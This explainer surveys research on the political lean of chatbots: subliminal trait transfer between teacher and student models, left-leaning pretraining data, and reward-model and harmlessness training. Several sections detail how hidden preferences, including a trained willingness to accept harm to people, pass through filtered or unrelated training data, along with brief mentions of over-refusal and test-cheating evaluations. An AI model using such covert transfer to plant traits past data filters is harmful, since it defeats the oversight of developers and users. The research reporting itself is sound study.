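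Fine-tuning probably changes a model's political lean in much the same way it changes style and persona. The base model needs no new skill to take a position on abortion. Its training data already includes countless arguments for every side, so fine-tuning only has to change which ones it gives by default. That would explain why a stance can change within a few hundred training steps while mathematical ability doesn't. Small models are less consistent in their positions, so a small student may copy the direction of its teacher's lean but not its consistency.

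Most of these experiments involve small models, and commercial developers train much larger ones for much longer. The best evidence at that scale concerns safety and not politics. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished products, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The paper also examined the models' responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts.

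The partly trained models behaved much like the products on all of these tests, which the team had not expected. The team cautions that this result may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Still, the result suggests that the pattern in *Value Drifts*, in which supervised fine-tuning sets a model's behavior and later stages adjust it, isn't confined to models small enough for a university to train.

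Deleting the political examples from the fine-tuning data might not remove an unwanted political lean from a model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that filtering out examples of other unwanted traits, such as Gemini's tendency to express negative emotion and its confusion about dates, often worked surprisingly poorly. If political leanings behave like those traits, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers might still pick up its leanings from answers that never mention politics.

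## Can a lean pass through training data that contains no politics?

Few of the ChatGPT answers that imitation models learn from are about politics, as the WildChat sample showed. A student model therefore has relatively few examples to learn a lean from, unless answers about recipes or algebra also carry the lean in some form. In that case, the student can learn it from the whole dataset.

Experiments since 2025 show that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences by training on text the teacher wrote, even if the text never mentions them. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student began as the same model, and ChatGPT and LLaMA did not. It is usually weak between unrelated models, although one experiment with ordinary science answers found a large effect.

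### A favorite animal hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains the basic procedure. Researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on only those numbers, without the instruction. Afterward the student often prefers owls too.

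Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this depends on the match between teacher and student. They used Pythia, a family of small open base models that includes versions started from different random weights and versions that saw the same pretraining text in a different order. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write number sequences, removed any that mentioned the animal, and trained students on the rest. Control students learned from numbers written by an unmodified model. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and how large the gain was in those runs.

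| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences did pass between separate model families. In the last row, 774 runs beat every control, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 229. But most runs failed, and the median gain excludes them. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

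Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters by training on the answers of a copy that was good at it. A Nemotron model, which is from a different family, scored 9.5 percent after the same kind of training, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised the Nemotron model's score to 80.9 percent, so it was able to learn the skill.

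A student can also fail to learn a preference that the data does contain. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama 3 students barely changed after training on number sequences, even though the researchers could approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction from those sequences.

### Why the starting weights matter

The original explanation considers a single training step. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that learning the preference changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers. For a small change, the two outputs differ by J Δ_T, where the matrix J records how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. One training step that shrinks this difference changes the student's weights by

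Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Here η is the step size. To check whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, which can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Because the teacher's step strengthened the preference, a small step by the student either strengthens it too or leaves it unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works through a fuller version of this argument for a small image classifier.

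In an invented model with only two weights, learning the preference changes the teacher's weights by (3, 1). The unrelated output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output rises by 3 − 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.5, the student matches this rise by changing its own weights by (1, −1). Its second weight moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but multiplying the two models' changes in each weight and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. Because this sum is positive, the student moved toward the teacher overall.

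Suppose the student instead started from different weights, and its output falls with the first weight and rises with the second. It closes the same gap by changing its weights by (−1, 1), and the sum is −2. This student matches the teacher's output just as well but moves away from the teacher's preference. The guarantee holds only if J is the same for both models, which requires identical or very similar starting weights.

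Real training takes many steps, and the one-step argument doesn't guarantee anything about the later ones. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested those later steps with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to recognize digits. Another copy, the student, had the same starting weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognized about 55 percent of digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

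The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. Their average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But the similarity was positive on 78 percent of the steps, and the small improvements added up. Removing the helpful part of each step reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, although the student copied the three outputs equally well.

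Two studies of language models give similar explanations for why the models need matching weights. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), both models must connect a preference to the same small changes in the numbers they write, and models usually share such arbitrary connections only if they started out alike. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student model learns a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that produces the preference. A vector taken from one model fits that model's own text better than another model's.

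### Divergence tokens and correct science answers

Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect in number sequences to what they call divergence tokens. Suppose one teacher model prefers owls and another prefers cats. Both would continue a list with 571, but the owl teacher would then write 298 and the cat teacher 436. In the owl teacher's data, 298 is a divergence token because the other teacher would have written something else there. When Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss, the students mostly stopped picking up the preference.

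Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, looked for the same thing in ordinary answers and between different models. They used 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision, to make two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. One learned to accept a risk of harming people when that served its goal, and the other learned to avoid the risk. On a test of similar management decisions, the first avoided harm 25 percent of the time and the second 56 percent. The two versions scored almost the same on knowledge tests.

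Both versions then answered the same science and general-knowledge questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained the students only on correct answers. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral's Ministral 8B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B.

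Each of the three students shifted toward the teacher it had learned from. Tang and Yen repeated the training for the two students with the largest shifts, leaving out the divergence tokens, which made up about 2 percent of the text (around 10 tokens in a 500-token answer). As a check, they also repeated it with the same number of random tokens left out instead.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm avoided after harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided after harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
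|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

The 27.7-point gap is nearly as large as the gap of about 31 points between the two teachers. However, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company and may have much in common. Granite is the better test of transfer between unrelated models, and its gap was almost as large.

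Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28 percent of the gap for Qwen2.5 and 64 percent for Granite, compared with leaving out random tokens. The students' accuracy on new science questions didn't change significantly. A small number of word choices therefore accounted for much of the trait, but the students still differed clearly without them.

The trait also survived rewriting. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that shuffling or paraphrasing number sequences destroys the effect. The science answers probably carry the trait partly in what they emphasize or how they reason, which a paraphrase can preserve. That would also explain why the effect did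 not need matching weights.

Some teacher-student pairs showed little effect. When Tang and Yen used Mistral Small 3.2 24B as the teacher, the gap was smaller in the Ministral student and nearly absent in Granite. They did not find out why. Even with Qwen as the teacher, learning from a harm-accepting teacher did not consistently change how often the students complied with harmful requests.

A willingness to trade safety for results is a broad habit of decision-making that may affect how a model explains almost anything. An opinion on immigration is narrower and less likely to appear in a chemistry answer. The *Imprinting* results therefore don't imply that every political opinion would pass through science answers as easily.

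### When students don't move toward the teacher

An earlier study, *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024), found much less orderly changes. The researchers took Alpaca's prompts, which they regard as neutral, and had LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral each answer all of them. They fine-tuned three models on each set of answers, then measured social bias with tests of stereotypes about race, gender, religion and similar topics.

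The scores changed by up to 36 percent overall, but not consistently toward the teacher's. Some students became less biased after learning from a more biased teacher. One model's score for disability bias rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after it trained on answers from a smaller model in the same family. Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings, which suggests that fine-tuning had an effect regardless of the teacher.

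The two studies made different comparisons, which could explain much of the disagreement. Tang and Yen compared two students whose teachers had opposite traits, so any change that fine-tuning causes in both students cancels out. Shimabucoro and colleagues mainly compared each student with itself before fine-tuning, so their results include those changes. Suppose two students start with the same bias score, fine-tuning on any answers raises it by 5 points, a biased teacher adds 1, and an unbiased teacher subtracts 1. The unbiased teacher's student then scores 4 points higher than before fine-tuning, but 2 points lower than the other student.

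Another difference is that Tang and Yen trained their teachers to disagree, whereas LLaMA 2 and Mixtral differed only because of their developers' choices. Any pull toward a teacher like LLaMA 2 or Mixtral may be small compared with the general effects of fine-tuning.

Shimabucoro and colleagues did find one kind of preference that students copied more predictably. When asked to choose the better of two answers, students trained on another model's text agreed with that model up to 13 percent more often than before.

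### A direct test of political lean

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested political lean directly. They selected 200 of the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, choosing ones on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers differed. They used these questions to fine-tune copies of Llama 3.1 8B into teachers that favored one party or the other. They made similar pairs of teachers for education and religion.

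A model's agreement score is

n_D / (n_D + n_R)

Here n_D is the number of questions on which the model gave the usual Democratic answer, and n_R is the number on which it gave the usual Republican answer. A score of 0.5 favors neither party. The Democratic-leaning teachers scored between 0.70 and 0.77, and the Republican-leaning ones between 0.22 and 0.26.

Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections that ask for no opinions: puzzles about what a sentence refers to, exam questions, and school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned three student models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B, on the answers. On average, students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. This held for party, education and religion, across all three collections and all three student models.

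The differences were small. The table gives the average gap between opposite models in percentage points, combining party, education and religion.

| Models | Questions covered in the teachers' opinion training | Other opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B (students) | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (students) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (students) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

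The students picked up between 2 and 13 percent of their teachers' gap, depending on the model and the questions. The Llama student, which comes from the same developer as the teachers, did not pick up more than the OLMo student.

Part of the transferred preference may not be political. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the preferences they had trained into their models usually reversed too, so the models had evidently learned to some extent to favor high or low option numbers. A student that picked up this habit would seem to lean toward a party on a numbered questionnaire without having any political view. The gap also appeared after training on mathematics answers, which have no numbered options, and this is evidence against the explanation. But Liu and colleagues can't rule it out, because they still measured the students' politics with numbered options.

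Opinions about politicians may also be able to pass between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes filtered text datasets that pass hidden biases between families such as Gemma and GPT. The biases in its collection include ones about Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin.

### ChatGPT's answers and a LLaMA student

None of these experiments trained a student on ChatGPT's nonpolitical answers and then measured its political leanings. Only some of the conditions under which transfer occurred hold for a LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT's text.

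| Condition in the experiments | Does it hold for LLaMA and ChatGPT? |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student start from the same weights | No |
| The student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | No, only its text |
| Researchers train the teacher to have a strong, consistent trait | No |
| The answers are ordinary prose | Yes |
| One teacher writes all the answers | Only in some datasets |

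OpenAI and Meta trained their models separately, so the one-step argument gives no reason to expect a LLaMA model to pick up ChatGPT's lean from unrelated text. A student picks up preferences from a different model more readily when it trains on that model's probabilities, and Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairings of different models this way. But the developers of imitation models such as Alpaca and Vicuna had only the finished answers, so they could not use this method.

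*Imprinting* is the closest match to ChatGPT's case because its students learned from ordinary written answers, and some came from a different model family than their teacher. However, its teachers had been deliberately made to differ in their leanings, and ChatGPT's lean is milder than theirs. The datasets of ChatGPT outputs also mix teachers. WildChat, for example, includes answers from both GPT-3.5 and the more centrist GPT-4.

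Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the effect. If ChatGPT and another possible teacher differed by 20 points on Liu and colleagues' agreement score, and students picked up 2 to 13 percent of the gap, as they did in that study, two LLaMA models trained on nonpolitical answers from these teachers would differ by less than 3 points. The true figure could be larger, because developers often use many more than 5,000 examples, or smaller, because nobody trained ChatGPT to favor a party. Alpaca's answers, many with visible stances, raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 15 points, though on a different scale.

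Researchers could measure the effect directly by removing every political conversation from a dataset such as WildChat and having ChatGPT and a model with different politics answer the remaining requests. They would then fine-tune one copy of LLaMA on each set of answers and compare the political leanings of the two copies, using free-form questions and questionnaires with shuffled options.

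## Sources of the lean that do not need ChatGPT

An open chatbot and ChatGPT could share a lean without either one learning from the other. Their developers collected much the same web pages, used human ratings to improve the answers, and wanted truthful and harmless models. Each of these could push a model left by itself. The clearest evidence comes from text and models older than ChatGPT, which ChatGPT can't have influenced. Researchers had already found left-leaning opinions in many such models, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*

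### Political text in pretraining data

A base model learns to continue web pages, so if more pages argue for the left than for the right, left-wing continuations become more likely. Ceron and colleagues measured this imbalance in the pretraining data of three model families that share almost no text: Olmo 3, Pythia, and Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

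| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | Preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

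More than 90 percent of the documents in every dataset were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because when the two models were tested on news articles that people had already labeled, they found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

The imbalance in web text doesn't depend on ChatGPT. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI assembled in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, has the highest ratio of the four pretraining datasets. Dolma 3, whose web pages run to the end of 2024 and probably include some chatbot text, has one of the lowest. The steep ratios in the two post-training rows could partly reflect ChatGPT's own lean, because OpenAI's models wrote some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers.

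As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from well-known American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20 percent. But their list of the 94 most-visited outlets contains 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets, so most of this gap existed in American online news before anyone built a training dataset.

The team also had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed the eight policies it had used to score models. The stance of a dataset on a policy is

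(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. These are the results for the Pile.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 |
| Expanded welfare state | 971 | 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | 0.17 |
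| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

The first four policies are left-wing and the last four right-wing, so the Pile leans left on all eight, though barely on migration. The other datasets also lean left on all eight.

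### What the match between data and models can prove

Ceron and colleagues then calculated how closely each model's eight stance scores tracked those of its training data.

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
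| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The correlation is 0.91 for the base model and rises only to 0.96 for the fine-tuned one. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that models match their data by the end of pretraining. They also caution that their results show association, not causation, and there are three reasons to take that warning seriously.

One is the small number of policies. Eight points leave wide intervals, and Pythia's includes zero, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

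The correlation is high for almost any left-leaning model. An invented model that leans left by exactly 0.3 on every policy would score 0.3 on the four left-wing policies and −0.3 on the four right-wing ones. Its correlation with the Pile's stances would be 0.90, even though its scores don't reflect which issues the Pile's stances are strongest on. A correlation of about 0.9 therefore mostly confirms that the model and the data both lean left.

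The datasets also resemble one another too closely to tell apart. The stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If a model correlates with one dataset at *a*, and that dataset correlates with another at *b*, the model's correlation with the other dataset must be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.997, this comes to about 0.84. Falcon 2 must therefore match the Pile nearly as well as it matches RefinedWeb, although its developers didn't train it on the Pile. The method can't identify which dataset shaped a model or rule out a common influence on both, such as how GPT-5.4 mini and the questionnaire define each policy.

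### Experiments that change the text

To show that training text causes a political lean, researchers have to change the text and hold everything else constant. Feng and colleagues did this with two 2019 models, Meta's RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and OpenAI's GPT-2. They continued pretraining separate copies of each model on six collections of similar size, each drawn from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources in either news or Reddit posts. They first removed hateful posts to study the effect of ordinary partisan text.

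Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. Left-wing Reddit posts had the largest effect, moving RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. The team also split the text at January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump first became president. In most cases the later text moved the models further from the center than the earlier text, as one would expect if models pick up polarization from their training text.

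The shift also affected hate speech detection. When the team trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, those that had continued pretraining on left-wing text were generally better at spotting attacks on groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while some of those trained further on right-wing text were better at spotting attacks on white people and men. The differences were a few percentage points at most, but they show that partisan text can influence a model's judgments as well as its questionnaire answers.

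This is the best causal evidence for the pretraining explanation, and the two models in the experiment are older than ChatGPT. Its weakness is that the added text was all partisan, compared with about 5 percent of an ordinary pretraining dataset. RoBERTa also can't hold a conversation, so Feng and colleagues had it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose." The experiment shows the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in a chatbot trained on trillions of words of mixed text.

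### Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with their pretraining text on narrower questions. They used a survey of Americans' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. One question was whether states can ban in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic. Eight tuned models each answered every question 30 times. The team then searched five public text collections for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

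Two early Olmo models had the clearest results, because their pretraining data, Dolma, is public. The answers of the model with supervised fine-tuning correlated with Dolma at 0.57, and those of the model with further preference training at 0.63. Squared, these correlations mean the text accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation in the models' answers. The match is looser than in Ceron and colleagues' study, but it is based on four times as many questions.

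GPT-4o's answers, like those of most of the other models, also correlated with Dolma and two similar collections, although OpenAI keeps its pretraining data secret. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the collections have similar leanings. That fits well with the idea of a common cause, in which models from different companies agree because they learned from much the same internet.

However, the study is less informative about why the agreement is left-wing. Most models' answers didn't correlate significantly with those of either Democrats or Republicans. Llama 3 70B's answers did correlate with Democrats' (0.48), but they correlated about as strongly with a public approximation of its pretraining data (0.53).

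Xu and colleagues also found no significant link between Olmo's answers and its post-training data. They found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the fine-tuning data and for 10 in UltraFeedback, so this result is weak evidence against an effect. It doesn't contradict *Value Drifts*, which found that fine-tuning largely set a model's stances.

### Meta's explanation

Meta has publicly endorsed the pretraining explanation. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its announcement of the Llama 4 models, says that all leading chatbots have leaned left because of "the types of training data available on the internet," but gives no evidence for this. It also reports that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of requests on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and answered with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok.

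If those figures are right, Meta must have reduced the lean by changing what it selected from the web or how it trained the model afterward, since the internet didn't become more balanced between the two releases. Outside tests were less favorable. Llama 4 was the furthest left on economics of the open models that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested, and the least even-handed of the six models that Anthropic tested.

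The original LLaMA is another problem for Meta's explanation. Much of its training data also came from web pages, yet Feng and colleagues found it the most right-wing and authoritarian model they tested. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) cites this result and quotes experts who saw Meta's announcement as an attempt to please critics of "woke" AI. LLaMA's result doesn't refute Meta, because base models' questionnaire scores are noisy. But if the internet alone produced the lean, base models should show it more clearly than they do.

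Outsiders can't inspect Meta's training data to determine whether the lean came from ChatGPT. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM, which grades AI companies on disclosure, gives Meta a zero on whether it names its main public datasets. Meta also said it uses models to generate training data, but it didn't identify the public datasets that might contain outputs from other companies' models.

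### Human raters and reward models

The second source is the people whose ratings shape a chatbot through its reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the chatbot that this process aims at:

π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base is the model before this training, r(x, y) is the reward for the answer y to the request x, and β sets how much the reward counts. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

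The exponential can turn a slight preference shared by raters into a strong lean in the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the reward model scores the left-leaning one 0.5 higher. With β = 1, the left-leaning answer becomes e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the other, so the model gives it 62 percent of the time. With β = 4, it becomes about 7.4 times as likely, and the model gives it 88 percent of the time.

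Public reward models lean left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic in a similar style. All three public reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

Judging by its name, one of the three learned from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic described in April 2022. The dataset records people's choices between answers from Anthropic's own models, so its lean can't have come from ChatGPT. The most biased of the three, UltraRM, was also the largest, and it learned partly from GPT-4's ratings. Because UltraRM differs from the other two in both size and training data, the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 added to the lean.

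One weakness of the test is that GPT-3.5 wrote the statements. If it writes more fluently when arguing for left-wing positions, a reward model could prefer those statements for their quality and appear to have a political preference. Fulay and colleagues checked a sample of the pairs for relevance and quality, but they warn that machine-written test data can carry biases.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that the company had trained on human feedback before ChatGPT's release. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such training strengthens a model's political views, and Fulay and colleagues cite it as finding that models give right-leaning answers on some topics. Human feedback can therefore strengthen a model's views without moving all of them left.

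According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI said in early 2023 that the workers who fine-tune ChatGPT train it to decline to give opinions on controversial political questions. If ratings still gave ChatGPT a political lean, they may have done so through ordinary answers, where a rater's idea of a considerate or well-informed reply has some political content.

### Values that reward models bring with them

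Reward models may also get part of their lean from pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to predict ratings, and the existing model's preferences can remain after this training.

Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They recorded how each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed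 across 27 negative versions, such as those asking for the worst thing ever.

The same difference appeared in the language models underneath. To find the words that best separate two models, the researchers scored each word by

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. The first factor keeps rare words from dominating. A word that goes from 0.05 to 0.60 scores 0.325 × 2.48 ≈ 0.81, while one that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million scores almost nothing, although its probability has grown a hundredfold. When they compared a small Gemma with a small Llama, "Freedom" came out as the word that Llama favored most, and "Love" was near the other extreme.

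The team then trained its own reward models for both families, using the same settings and ratings. The gap between the families narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It nearly closed only with about 100,000 rated pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

These are general values, and they don't divide neatly into left and right. On a standard list of moral terms, the Llama-based models responded to the positive questions by ranking words about authority, which conservatives tend to stress, and fairness, which liberals tend to stress, higher. The Gemma-based models favored care, a liberal priority, along with loyalty and sanctity, which are conservative ones. The study therefore shows that reward models inherit some values from the models they start from, but not that they inherit a left lean. Researchers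 can't attribute a reward model's lean to its raters without checking the model it started from.

Similar ratings narrowed the gap between two unrelated model families, so companies that use the same public preference datasets could end up with similar chatbots even if none of them trains on ChatGPT's answers.

### Training for truth

Fulay and colleagues tested whether the lean came from people's subjective preferences by training reward models on facts instead. They started from three sizes of the Pythia base model and trained the reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, questions that models tend to answer falsely; FEVER, claims based on Wikipedia; SciQ, science questions; and 4,000 simple true and false statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

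In 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, the reward models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements than to the right-leaning ones, and the gap usually grew with model size. Nobody had trained these models on political preferences, and the team had removed the little political content it found in the datasets, such as 35 SciQ examples about climate change.

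The lean varied by topic. The table gives the average reward for right-leaning statements minus the average for left-leaning ones, calculated from Fulay and colleagues' published coefficients. A positive number means right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Models trained on preferences | Models trained on truth |
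|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | 0.15 |
| Taxation | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Both kinds of model slightly favored the right-leaning side on taxes, and the truth-trained ones favored it more clearly on the death penalty. Climate change fits the idea that accuracy favors the left, because the right more often disputes established science on that topic. Labor unions, which produced the largest left lean among the truth-trained models, fit it less well. Whether unions are good for workers is partly a factual question, but science quizzes don't contain the answer.

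Fulay and colleagues considered whether the models had learned style rather than facts. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations, for example, a model could penalize both for the negations. To test this, they trained a simple model that looks only at runs of three words. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the lean there, but its results showed no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets. The researchers did not identify the cause.

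Pretraining is a plausible source of the lean. All of these reward models started from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, the pretraining dataset with the highest left-to-right ratio in Ceron and colleagues' comparison. A model trained to separate true statements from false ones will use whatever associations it already has. If reliable-sounding text in the Pile tends to come from left-leaning writers, training a model to prefer true statements would also strengthen its preference for left-leaning ones. Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models keep the values of their base models makes this more likely. One could test this by training the same models to prefer the false statements. If they still favored the left, training for truth would not be the cause.

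### Training for harmlessness

Developers also train chatbots to avoid harm, and many harm rules concern subjects that divide the parties. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data shows signs of this. When Ceron and colleagues grouped its politically labeled documents by topic, some groups had keywords such as "stereotypes," "harmful" and "respectful." These groups look like chatbot answers to prejudiced requests. The prompt for the labeling models listed social justice as a left-leaning position, so an answer that objects to a racist stereotype could count as left-leaning even if a conservative would also object to the stereotype.

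A simpler explanation is that companies want to avoid controversy. Rettenberger, a researcher who tested models on statements from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting website, found them closer to left-wing parties in every experiment. He told Communications of the ACM that he had expected this, because developers train models to be uncontroversial and right-leaning views are often more contentious. But caution explains refusals and balanced answers better than support for higher taxes on the wealthy, since the safest response to a contentious question is to take no side.

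### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025) makes the strongest claim about this source. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, he argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias." He uses "alignment" as many companies do, to mean training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.

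Hagendorff argues that harmlessness and honesty both contribute to the lean. In practice, harmlessness means rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which rest on ideas of fairness and inclusion that progressives stress. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, but he finds none of these in the companies' alignment guidelines. An honest model follows the evidence and expert consensus, so it contradicts people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such people are more common on the far right. He cites Fulay and colleagues' results in support.

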